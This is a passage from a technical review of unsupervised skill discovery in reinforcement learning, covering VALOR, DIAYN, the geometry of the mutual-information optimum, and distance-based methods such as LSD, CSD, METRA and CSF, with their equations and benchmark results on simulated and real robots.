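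On the half cheetah, VALOR mastered 64 codes much sooner with this curriculum than when it started with all 64. It also helped to give each code its own learned vector of 32 numbers instead of a bare label. The curriculum made results vary less between random seeds, but it did not consistently widen the range of behaviours. In a simple environment with a moving point, it let one agent learn hundreds of behaviours that the decoder could tell apart. Achiam and colleagues caution that this may only divide behaviours the agent already had into finer classes.

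Later tests of the curriculum gave mixed results. In *One After Another* (2022), a similar schedule improved DIAYN on the ant but left many "dead" skills, which slowed the addition of new ones. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023), the curriculum did not help DIAYN in two mazes. The added skills crowded around the starting point, and the discriminator became less accurate. Adding codes does not fix the low reward that an untrained discriminator gives in unfamiliar states. Strouse and colleagues measured that problem on a grid of 104 cells in four rooms. Their basic agent had 128 codes but learned no more than 30 skills and barely left the first room.

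### The comparison with VIC and DIAYN

Achiam and colleagues trained all three methods with 64 codes and three random seeds, which gave 192 behaviours for each method and robot. They measured how far the half cheetah, the ant and a swimming robot travelled, and how many full turns the ant made. All three methods produced similar ranges of speed and direction. The half cheetah and the ant did well, but few of the swimmer's behaviours moved it a meaningful distance.

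DIAYN learned faster, which Achiam and colleagues attribute to its step-by-step reward, but it was also more likely to learn to reach a fixed state and stay there. Eysenbach and colleagues had suggested that DIAYN could handle more complex tasks than VALOR partly because it judges individual states. The comparison supports them on learning speed but not on the variety of skills.

However, this comparison does not test DIAYN at its best, because Achiam and colleagues trained every method with the same basic policy-gradient algorithm, whereas DIAYN was designed around soft actor-critic. Their DIAYN skills produced less movement than those Eysenbach and colleagues reported, and they suspect the change of algorithm is the reason. They also warn that their results are not definitive, since judging whether behaviours are interesting is partly subjective.

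Another experiment replaced the decoder with arbitrary rewards. Each code received a random direction in state space, and the policy earned more reward for states further along it. The swimmer hardly moved, and the ant's behaviour varied widely between runs of the same code. Within each seed, the half cheetah learned little more than one forward speed and one backward speed. The decoder therefore provided a benefit that arbitrary rewards of this form did not, although the random rewards were also hard to train on.

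### Ant-Maze

Achiam and colleagues tested whether the skills help with a later task by placing the ant in a maze where obstacles blocked the way to a goal. They froze a VALOR policy and trained a new upper level to control it. For comparison, they trained the same two-level agent from scratch, an agent with no lower level, and an upper level on top of a frozen random network.

The VALOR agent performed as well as the two-level agent trained from scratch and the agent with no lower level, with a similar learning curve. The agent with the random network did poorly. VALOR's skills were therefore flexible enough for the maze, but practising without a task did not make learning the maze faster, even though the researchers had picked a particularly good VALOR policy for the trial. They found no clear evidence that hierarchies built on such skills outperform policies trained directly on the task.

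### The hand and the toddler

Achiam and colleagues also tried two more complex bodies. The first was a simulated hand with 48 numbers in its state and 20 in its action. With the curriculum, every agent mastered 64 codes in fewer than 2,000 training iterations. Some results looked natural, such as pointing, bringing thumb and forefinger together, and a rude gesture. In others, the fingers splayed into positions that would hurt a person.

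The second was a humanoid called the toddler, with a 335-dimensional state and a 35-dimensional action. After 15,000 iterations it had reached only 40 codes, its behaviours were extremely unnatural, and it had not discovered crawling or walking.

Achiam and colleagues attribute the unnatural movements to the objective, which rewards skills only for being distinguishable and so does not favour natural movements. The movements people consider natural are a tiny part of everything a complex body can do. They suggest that these movements form a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, which has no area and which a randomly chosen point will almost certainly miss.

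This explains why the toddler's behaviours looked strange, but not why there were so few of them, since strange behaviours can be just as easy to tell apart. The toddler may have learned so few partly because its body is hard to control. Kim and colleagues trained a low-level policy to move the ant's state in any requested direction, then ran their own version of VALOR on top of it. VALOR found far more varied skills with the low-level policy than without it.

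Achiam and colleagues found that agents in complex environments tend to encode the skill code in trivial ways, such as by dividing a narrow region of possible states among all the codes. A more powerful decoder can make this worse because it learns to detect differences too small for a person to notice. Achiam and colleagues concluded that future decoders would have to separate trajectories by differences that people find meaningful, and one later method, *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), uses a set of reference motions.

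## What the mutual-information optimum contains and leaves out

When VIC, DIAYN or VALOR learns poor skills, the fault may lie in the training or in the objective itself. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) isolates the objective by examining the skills a learner would have if it maximised the mutual information between states and skills perfectly. Each of these skills is optimal for some task. Many other optimal behaviours are missing, but together the skills are still a good starting point for learning an unknown task.

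The model is simpler than any real program. The world has a finite number of states, and a skill can be any policy, whereas in practice all skills share one network. The learner chooses how often to use each policy, and its skills are the policies with a probability above zero. The objective resembles DIAYN's but omits its bonus for random action, which can move skills away from the optimum described here.

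### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The analysis describes a policy by how often it visits each state. With the discount factor γ, the share of visits that goes to state s is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In a world with three states, a policy is therefore a list of three shares, and one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle stands for spending all the time in one state.

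The agent can't produce every distribution of state visits. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare this restriction to a conservation law, in which probability enters at the starting state and then flows only where the environment and the policy carry it. If γ is 0.9 and every episode starts in state 1, at least a tenth of the discounted visits go to state 1 whatever the agent does.

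The points that the agent can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, corners and no dents. It has no dents because the agent can toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide which of two policies to follow. With a fair coin, its visits are the average of the two policies' visits, and a biased coin gives any other point on the line between them. A single policy can produce the same visits without the coin by mixing the two policies' action probabilities in each state, with more weight on the policy that visits that state more often.

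Now suppose a task assigns a reward r(s) to each state. The expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

Σ ρ(s) r(s),

so the reward acts as a direction, and the best policy is the reachable point that lies farthest in that direction. (The ant's torque penalty depends on the action, but one can handle such rewards by adding the previous action to the state.)

For any reward, some optimal policy lies at a corner of the polytope. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, so it earns the same weighted average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best corner's reward. Conversely, every corner is optimal for some reward, because a hyperplane can touch the polytope at that corner alone, and a reward vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and pointing away from the polytope gives that corner the highest expected reward.

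A learner with one policy for each corner would have an optimal policy for any reward based on states. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set of policies the vertex discovery problem.

### Why the skills lie far from the average

Maximising mutual information solves only part of this problem. Let ρ_z be the state distribution of skill z, and let ρ̄ be the average over all skills, weighted by how often the learner uses them. The mutual information is then the average divergence of the skills from ρ̄:

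I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄).

To maximize mutual information, the learner uses policies whose state visits differ as much as possible from the average. A mixture of corners is always closer to the average than the farthest corner in it, so the learned skills all lie at corners. Each skill is therefore optimal for some reward, though the agent is not necessarily pursuing that reward.

At the optimum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, and no reachable policy is farther away. If a policy were farther away, the learner could raise the mutual information by using it more. But using a policy more also moves the average toward it. If the learner used only the most extreme policy, the average would equal that policy and the mutual information would be zero.

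### Three rooms

Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which takes it from anywhere to a different one of three rooms. If we count its visits from the first press, always pressing button 1 gives the distribution (1, 0, 0) over rooms, and the other two buttons give (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Mixtures of presses fill the triangle with these three corners.

If the learner uses the three pure skills equally often, the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each skill's divergence from it is ln(1 ÷ 1/3) = ln 3, or 1.099 nats, so the mutual information is also ln 3, the maximum for three states. A fourth skill that split its time equally between rooms 1 and 2 would have a divergence of only ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, so the learner gives it no probability. The three pure skills cover all three corners, and for any reward on the rooms, one of them is optimal.

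Now make the buttons less reliable and add three more. An "aim" button takes the agent to its own room 80 per cent of the time and to each of the others 10 per cent of the time. An "avoid" button never leads to its own room, and takes the agent to either of the others with equal probability. The polytope now has six corners:

| Button | Visits to rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Divergence from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in nats | Learned? |
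|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.460 | Yes |
| Aim at 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.460 | Yes |
| Aim at 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.460 | Yes |
| Avoid 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.405 | No |
| Avoid 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.405 | No |
| Avoid 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.405 | No |

Using the three aiming skills equally often gives 0.460 nats of information. Spreading use equally over all six skills would leave the average unchanged but reduce the information to 0.433 nats, so the optimum leaves out half of the corners.

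Suppose room 3 has a hole in the floor and the task is to stay out of it. The "avoid 3" button does this perfectly, but each press under a learned skill has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in room 3. A higher-level controller could not reduce that chance below 10 per cent, even if it switched between the learned skills at every step.

Sometimes the optimum uses fewer skills than there are states. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) constructs a three-state world where the achievable state distributions form a triangle with corners at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Skills at the first two corners alone give 0.253 nats of mutual information, and using the third a tenth of the time lowers this to 0.237. The learner therefore drops the third skill, although it visits state 1 twice as often as the other two skills do and would be the best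 policy for a task that rewards only that state.

### The limit on distinct skills

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the optimum contains at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, provided that the corners are not "concyclic". Corners are concyclic when more of them than usual lie at the same divergence from one point.

The proof works by counting unknowns and equations. The average distribution has |S| probabilities that sum to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free. The skills' common divergence from this average is another unknown, making |S| in total. Each skill adds one equation, because its divergence must equal the common value, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns. Any further corner could satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

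The number of corners can be far larger. Each corner contains a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, so with |A| actions there can be up to |A|^|S| corners. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners, but the learner can find at most ten distinct skills. Adding skill codes can't raise that limit, and the learner would use the extra codes for duplicate skills.

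Letting the observer see actions as well as states does not necessarily help either. The limit then rises to |S| × |A|, but the additional skills may differ only in their actions and not in how often they visit each state. In a three-state example with six corners that Eysenbach and colleagues computed, the two versions of the objective each covered three corners.

Yang and colleagues show that when there are ties, several sets of skills can reach the same maximum, including sets in which two skills are nearly alike. Drawing the codes uniformly doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, four corners tie and the learner has four codes, but the optimum with a uniform draw puts two codes at one corner and two at another.

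For the ant, whose state is a list of real numbers, the limit matters little in practice, because a program with 50 or 64 codes has far fewer codes than there are states. The preference for extreme policies could still matter, since it counts against useful behaviours closer to the average.

### The best start against the worst reward

A learner that can't have every optimal policy ready may still be able to start within reach of them all. Suppose that the agent starts with the state distribution ρ, and an adversary who knows ρ then chooses the most inconvenient reward r. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as

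C(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ max over ρ⁺ of Σ ρ⁺(s) r(s) − Σ ρ*(s) r(s) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ],

where ρ, ρ* and ρ⁺ must all be reachable. The first term is the reward of the best policy, ρ⁺, and the second is the reward that the agent earns after adapting. Their difference is the regret, the reward that the agent still misses. The last term charges the agent for the distance it has moved. The theorem states that

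min over ρ of max over r of C(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(S; Z),

and that the best starting distribution is ρ̄, the average state distribution of the skills that maximise the information. No other start guarantees a lower cost against the worst reward. To start there, the agent draws one of its skills at random, with the learned probabilities, and follows it.

The agent can always move to the best policy, which brings the regret to zero and leaves a penalty of KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The total penalty under any reward is therefore at most the divergence of the farthest reachable policy from ρ. The adversary can force this maximum by choosing that policy as ρ⁺ and setting r(s) = ln ρ⁺(s) − ln ρ(s). The best starting point is therefore the one that minimizes the divergence of the farthest reachable policy. This smallest worst-case divergence equals the maximum mutual information, a classic result in information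 theory. As training pushes the skills apart, it also pulls their average towards the policy farthest from that average.

In the world with six buttons, the average start has a worst-case adaptation penalty of 0.460 nats. The adversary can make "aim at 1" the best policy by setting the reward to 0.875 in room 1 and −1.204 in the other two. An agent that did not adapt would then have a regret of 0.97, so it does better to switch fully to "aim at 1" and take the penalty of 0.46. If the agent had started as a specialist in "aim at 1", the adversary could make "avoid 1" the best policy, and the penalty would be 1.61.

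### What the assumed adaptation omits

The cost formula treats adaptation as a single exact step in the space of state distributions. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how the agent collects data, estimates its state distribution and updates the policy's weights, and they call the assumed procedure a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. A real learner adjusts weights and has to explore to find out how each adjustment changes the states it visits. Its network may also be unable to represent some policies, which would leave holes in the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues don't know how these holes would affect the number of skills or their average.

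The theorem also assumes an unusual starting point, the average of all the skills. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the agent chooses one skill and trains it further on the task reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The DIAYN experiments followed this procedure, so the theorem doesn't explain why learning was faster in them.

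Yang and colleagues relax this part of the theorem by letting the agent start from the learned skill closest to the new task's optimum. How good this start is depends on where the individual skills lie, which the mutual information doesn't fully determine. They propose also measuring how much information the state gives about whether a particular skill is in use, and taking the minimum over all skills. They prove that raising this minimum lowers an upper bound on the worst-case cost if there are many states and the task's optimum is far from the average.

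Their cost is still a divergence between state distributions, so it also leaves out the updating of weights. It is infinite whenever the optimum never visits a state that the skill sometimes visits, as in the task of staying out of room 3. In a test on the ant, their measure correlated at 0.95 with performance on later navigation tasks, compared with 0.92 for mutual information. But the test compared only three agents, one of them untrained, which is too few to show that either measure predicts better.

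Yang and colleagues also give a procedure that in theory finds every corner. It learns one skill at a time and places each as far as possible from anything a mixture of the earlier skills could achieve. When they tried it in a branching maze, the last skill moved away from the others but missed an unexplored branch.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) removes the adaptation step. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent must produce a policy immediately from a description of the reward. Ollivier proves that one can train directly for this goal under broad assumptions about which rewards are likely, such as a random reward in every state. This last assumption leads to almost the same objective as VISR, an earlier method that combines mutual information with features for predicting future rewards. The result justifies VISR without relying on idealised adaptation,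 but it concerns performance over an assumed range of rewards and doesn't guarantee performance on the worst one.

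## Rewarding distance and guiding discovery

Skills trained only to be recognisable often never leave the starting area, and when they don't, the limit on how many distinct skills a learner can have matters little. Researchers have responded by rewarding skills for covering distance as well as for being distinct and, more recently, by having people indicate which behaviours are worth finding.

### Why recognisable skills stay close together

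Mutual information ignores distance, so two skills can get the full score even if the states they reach are only a centimetre apart. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) blame this property for the static skills that earlier methods tend to produce.

DIAYN's discriminator, like VIC's, tends to give low rewards in unfamiliar states. Suppose there are four codes, and the ant holds a pose that lets the discriminator give the true code a probability of 0.99. The pseudo-reward is 1.376 nats per step, and perfect recognition would raise it only to 1.386. An empty part of the floor lies 50 steps away, and the discriminator can only guess along the way, so the reward for those steps is zero. The ant therefore forgoes 50 × 1.376 = 68.8 nats by making the trip. At a gain of 0.01 nats per step, it would need almost 7,000 steps at its destination to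 make up for this loss, but the episode ends after 1,000.

The policy loses even more reward if the discriminator is confidently wrong about the states along the way. A policy that avoids unfamiliar states also never collects the data that would correct the discriminator. DIAYN's skills did spread out from a narrow hallway into a room, but they overlapped in the hallway and could earn more reward by separating. Once skills are easy to tell apart, separating them further adds almost no reward.

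Strouse and colleagues, among others, add a bonus for exploration. The methods below build distance into the pseudo-reward itself.

### Distance and difficulty

Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), published in 2022, trains a network φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, with as many entries as the skill code z. For a step from state s to state s′, the policy's reward is

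(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z.

This multiplies each entry of the change in φ by the matching entry of z and adds up the results, so the reward is high when φ moves a long way in the direction of z. Training could inflate this reward by simply making φ larger. LSD prevents that with the constraint

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

for any two states x and y. The embedding can then move a long way only if the state does.

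But the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖ treats every number in the state alike. In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm can push an object across a table. Waving the gripper changes the state as much as moving the object does, and it is easier. Park and colleagues found that both LSD and DIAYN learned to move the gripper and ignored the object. Earlier researchers had sometimes avoided this problem by restricting the learner to the parts of the state they cared about, but this adds a human preference to a method meant to be unsupervised.

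Park and colleagues' own method, controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), replaces the straight-line distance with a measure of difficulty. A second network predicts the next state under the current skills, giving a mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ(s), which describes how much the next state usually varies. The distance is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of the step's predicted probability, so rare steps count as long ones. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 1 centimetre per step and the object's by 1 millimetre, and the predicted change is zero for both. Moving the gripper 1 centimetre then gives a distance of 1, while moving the object just as far gives (10 ÷ 1)² = 100. As the arm gets better at pushing and the object's typical variation grows to 5 millimetres, the distance for the same push falls to (10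 ÷ 5)² = 4. The reward for movements that have become easy therefore shrinks, and training shifts to harder ones.

This measure also doesn't depend on the units of the state. In FetchPush, CSD learned to push the object in many directions. Park and colleagues describe this as the first such result in that environment without supervision or hand-picked features.

### METRA's reward for net displacement

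A camera image has no useful straight-line distance, because a small movement of the robot can change thousands of pixels. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, use temporal distance instead, the smallest number of steps that gets the agent from one state to another. METRA keeps LSD's reward,

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z,

but its constraint applies to states one step apart:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1.

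If one step can move the embedding by at most 1, then two states 100 units apart in φ must be at least 100 steps apart in the environment.

Take a two-dimensional code, z = (0.6, 0.8), and an episode of four steps:

| Step | Change in φ | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

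The embedding has moved by (2.2, 0.6) in all, and 2.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.8, which equals the running total. This always happens, because each intermediate φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀ z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀ z.

Before discounting, the policy's total reward is therefore its net displacement along z. Four full-length steps along z would have earned 4. A robot that holds even a recognisable pose earns nothing, whereas DIAYN would reward it at every step.

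Because φ is trained on the same objective, its few dimensions come to represent whatever takes longest to change. An ant can rearrange its legs in a few steps but can keep moving across the floor for hundreds, so φ represents position and leaves out most leg poses. METRA therefore covers only the directions in which states are furthest apart in time, rather than every state.

Park and colleagues derive METRA by replacing the divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The reward above is a simplified form that depends only on the final state.

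The METRA paper compares its method with 11 earlier ones. The ant and the half cheetah received numerical states, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot in a kitchen received images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA covered the most ground in most environments and was the first method to learn varied locomotion from images on the quadruped and the humanoid. When a higher-level controller used the frozen skills to learn five tasks, METRA was best or nearly best on all of them.

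Park and colleagues still made some choices themselves. They coloured the floor so that images would show the robot's position, which is the kind of slowly changing feature that METRA favours. They also set the size of the skill code separately for each robot.

Another group, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), later measured the gap in *COLLIE*. They divided the ant's floor into unit squares and counted the squares that its skills reached, subtracting those in forbidden holes. DIAYN scored 4, LSD 933 and METRA 1,179. On a humanoid that learned from images, the scores were 4, 4 and 22, so METRA still did best but covered little ground.

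METRA treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions. This could be a serious limitation where one direction is much harder, such as climbing back onto a ledge rather than falling off it.

### The dispute over mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success does not require abandoning mutual information. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They first note that METRA's theory limits the length of every step in φ, but its program applies a single penalty weight to all steps, which limits only their average squared length. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the average squared length was 0.9884, with individual steps spread around it. The trained network therefore does not strictly guarantee that moving 100 units in φ takes at least 100 steps.

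They then show that φ's training objective is close to a known lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a step:

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z] − E[ln E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z′)].

Here z′ is a code drawn at random. The bound is high when the change in φ matches the agent's code better than it matches random codes. Its second term penalises long steps, much as METRA's constraint does. For short steps, this penalty is roughly the squared length divided by 2d, where d is the number of entries in the code. With d = 2, the predicted slope against squared length is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.2309.

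METRA's policy is harder to fit into this account because it maximises only the first term of the bound. Maximising the whole bound would also mean subtracting the second term, and a full-length step along a two-dimensional z would then earn a reward of about 0.76 instead of 1. Zheng and colleagues call the subtracted term "anti-exploration" and interpret METRA's policy as maximising mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

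Their alternative to METRA, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ directly on the bound and gives the policy the same reward. Another network predicts the total future change in φ, and multiplying that prediction by z gives the expected future reward. Because CSF doesn't need METRA's adjustable penalty weight, it removes three settings, though it adds one.

In tests with ten random seeds, CSF matched the coverage of the best earlier methods on four of six environments. It clearly beat METRA on Robobin, a robot-arm task, but covered less ground on the quadruped. It was better than METRA at reaching goals without further training on the ant, and somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen robot. Both methods were sensitive to the size of the skill code, and neither worked reliably in a five-room game whose layout changed between episodes.

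The two methods perform similarly enough to show that φ can be learned without Wasserstein distances. But when Zheng and colleagues put the subtracted term back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the change in φ with other functions of the two states. Maximising mutual information can therefore produce a useful φ, but the exploration seems to come from rewarding the policy for displacement in φ's space. On this point, the evidence supports Park and colleagues' original complaint that maximising mutual information alone gives the policy too little incentive to cover distance.

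### Old data and new starting points

Most of these methods store past episodes and train on them repeatedly. But φ keeps changing, so a direction that meant "north" early in training may later mean "east", while the stored episode keeps its old code. To correct this, Park, Oh and colleagues' GenDa method (*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, 2026) recomputes each stored episode's code as the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T) under the current φ. Since φ could satisfy this objective by giving every episode the same direction, they add a term that spreads the directions out.

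The GenDa paper also found that METRA's skills often failed when the robot started somewhere new. The policy had learned to rely on absolute position, so the same skill code produced different paths from different starting points. GenDa therefore gives the policy a compressed description of the state, trained to leave out what φ already contains. For a walking robot, this mostly removes location and keeps the body's posture.

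The researchers then froze the skills and trained a higher-level controller to reach goals. The table gives success rates for robots with numerical states, averaged over four seeds:

| Robot and task | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
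| Quadruped, random start | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

METRA does as well as GenDa on the quadruped from the usual starting position but almost always fails from a random one. Wide coverage during discovery is therefore weak evidence that a skill will work elsewhere. The agent's situation affects how well a skill runs, but it still does not determine which skill the agent uses.

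GenDa also needs less training. After 2 million steps of discovery, its humanoid reached goals from the usual start 73 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent after 10 million. The extra training helped more in the hard maze, where success rose from 14 to 41 per cent. Park, Oh and their co-workers warn that any objective that rewards distance favours large movements and can hinder the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

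### Repetition and reference motions

METRA rewards only net displacement in φ's latent space, so a trajectory that ends where it began in that space receives no total reward. This is a problem for walking when the state includes the body's pose but not its location. The body returns to nearly the same pose after every stride, so a full stride receives almost no total reward.

*Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) replaces the open-ended embedding with a circle. An encoder places states around the circle according to how many steps separate them, and the policy gets a reward for moving around the circle. The period is adjustable, so one policy can learn both fast and slow cycles. Combining the method with METRA reportedly gives a more varied set of skills than either alone.

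The humanoid in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* has 69 action dimensions, almost twice as many as VALOR's toddler, which never learned to walk. With METRA, the humanoid moved its limbs and head independently and at random. The researchers supplied 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the humanoid began practicing, they trained an encoder to map all the states in one recording to the same direction on a sphere, and different recordings to different directions.

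They then used DIAYN's pseudo-reward with this encoder in place of a discriminator trained from scratch. With z_m for the direction of recording m, and μ(s) for the direction the encoder gives to state s, the reward is

r = C + κ μ(s)ᵀ z_m,

where C and κ are constants. The reward is highest when the robot's state resembles the recording, so a signal designed for telling skills apart becomes one for imitation. In other episodes the program draws a random direction, and the policy learns variations under the same kind of reward. Starting each episode from a recorded pose keeps the variations close to human movement.

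From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. It also learned to punch at targets that were not in the data. In one test, the researchers gave it both a goal to reach and a style of movement. When the goal was in front of the humanoid and the requested style was backward walking, it took a wide detour to keep moving backwards, while Meta-Motivo, a method based more directly on imitation, switched to walking forwards. Meta-Motivo's reproductions of the recordings looked more natural on four of five types of motion, but their body positions were less accurate on four of the five.

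Here people express their preferences before discovery begins, by choosing the recordings. The humanoid learns variations of punching and sidestepping because someone included recordings of those motions.

### Labels from people

METRA explores a dangerous area as readily as a safe one. COLLIE, Luan and colleagues' method, adds a small number of labels to METRA's training. A labeller marks short segments of behaviour, usually 20 steps long, as bad, neutral or good. For any other state s, the program finds the distance in φ to the nearest state with each label and combines these distances into a weight w(s) between 0 and 2. The reward becomes

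r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z.

If the distances to the nearest good, neutral and bad states are 0, 1 and 3, the weight is 1.67. If the good and bad distances are swapped, it is 0.33. A full-length step along z therefore gets five times as much reward in the good area as in the bad one. But the weight never falls below zero, so the agent still gets some reward for moving along z through a bad area.

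Luan and colleagues used 40 labelled segments for most tasks and 100 for those with images. The table shows the number of safe squares reached minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five seeds. The last column uses weights the researchers wrote by hand with full knowledge of the rules.

| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
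| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Quadruped from images, stay in the north | −201 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid from images, avoid holes | 22 | 81 | 75 |

The benefit is large when much of the floor is forbidden, but there is none when the ant only has to avoid holes. With ten labels instead of 40, the score for staying in the north fell to 801 and varied widely between seeds. Better coverage also does not make every skill safe. In a later task that penalised leaving the permitted range, the average COLLIE skill scored −913, compared with 210 for DIAYN, whose skills hardly left the start.

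A label of good or bad doesn't distinguish running from jumping. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask the labeller to name the type of behaviour or mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and part of each skill code specifies one of the relevant types. The total reward is

r = r_exploration + r_diversity + w r_relevance,

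where r_relevance is high when the network assigns the behaviour to the type in the code. The weight w starts at zero and grows as labels arrive, so the robot explores before the labels begin to steer it. Dividing the codes equally among the types stops all the skills from settling on the easiest one.

With 1,400 labels, this method generally beat label-free methods on running, walking and similar tasks with four simulated robots. However, Hussonnois and colleagues defined the relevant behaviours as the test tasks, and a simulated labeller used the task rewards to choose its labels. The method therefore received information about the test that the label-free methods lacked. The comparison with HaSD is fairer because HaSD received the same number of labels, in the form of preferences between pairs of behaviours. The method's advantage over HaSD was clear after further training on the task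 but uncertain before it.

Real people played little part in either study. COLLIE's labeller was a program that applied the researchers' rules. Hussonnois and colleagues labelled 400 segments themselves in about 20 minutes, for a point moving around a flat room with four relevant areas. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30 per cent of the time, yet the resulting skills looked similar. This result is encouraging, but a humanoid's gait is much harder to judge than a point's path.

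### A real quadruped

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) kept the mutual information reward but changed what the discriminators receive. They used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. When one discriminator received everything about the robot's motion, the reward rose quickly, but in most of the 100 skills the robot just stood still in different poses.

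They replaced it with three discriminators. One receives the body's velocities, another its tilt, and the last its joint positions and speeds. The pseudo-reward is the average of the three scores:

r = (1/3) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(z | oᵢ) − ln p(z),

where oᵢ is what discriminator i receives. With 100 equally likely codes, the maximum is ln 100, or 4.61. A robot that stands still in a distinctive pose but has the usual tilt can satisfy only the joint discriminator. If the other two are at chance, it earns at most a third of that maximum, so it has a reason to vary its movement as well.

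To measure variety, Cui and colleagues divided the range of each velocity and tilt measurement into 50 intervals and counted how many the skills reached. The three discriminators together gave 58.7 per cent coverage. A single discriminator gave 22.2 per cent with full information, 42.9 per cent with velocities alone and 49.6 per cent with velocities and tilt. The reported improvement of 18.3 per cent is relative to that last figure, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. The measure leaves out joint positions, so it does not capture the variety of poses that the discriminator with full information produced.

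The robot learned in simulation, where the researchers varied friction, mass, motor strength and delays to prepare it for real conditions. They then ran the skills on a physical A1, which walked in a range of poses and gaits, but they report no success rate for these trials.

The full reward also penalizes bouncing, rolling, pitching, high torque, jerky movement and collisions, with weights that the researchers set by hand. No task reward specifies where the A1 should go, but people decided in advance which ways of moving to penalize.

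## How a skill is chosen

Discovery methods draw skill codes at random, so once the agent has a task, something else must choose among the skills. A controller trained on the task reward can do this, as can a planner that predicts where each skill leads. The agent can also learn from recordings which skills earlier agents used in similar states. Language-model agents such as Voyager search a skill library instead. All these methods choose a skill based on the situation, but each uses a different part of the agent to do so.

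### A controller trained on the task

Eysenbach and colleagues put a higher-level controller on top of DIAYN's skills. The controller receives the same state as the skills, picks a skill code, runs that skill for k steps and then picks again. In a simple test, a point had to reach one of 25 goals spread evenly over a box. The skills covered the box so well that the controller needed to choose only once, and the reward rose with the number of skills available.

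Two harder tasks used simulated robots. The half cheetah had to jump over hurdles 25 centimetres high and 3 metres apart, and the controller chose a skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a 4-metre square. It got 1 point each time it came within half a metre of the correct next corner and nothing otherwise, so the maximum was 5. Each of its skills ran for 100 steps and an episode lasted at most 1,000, so the controller made at most ten choices.

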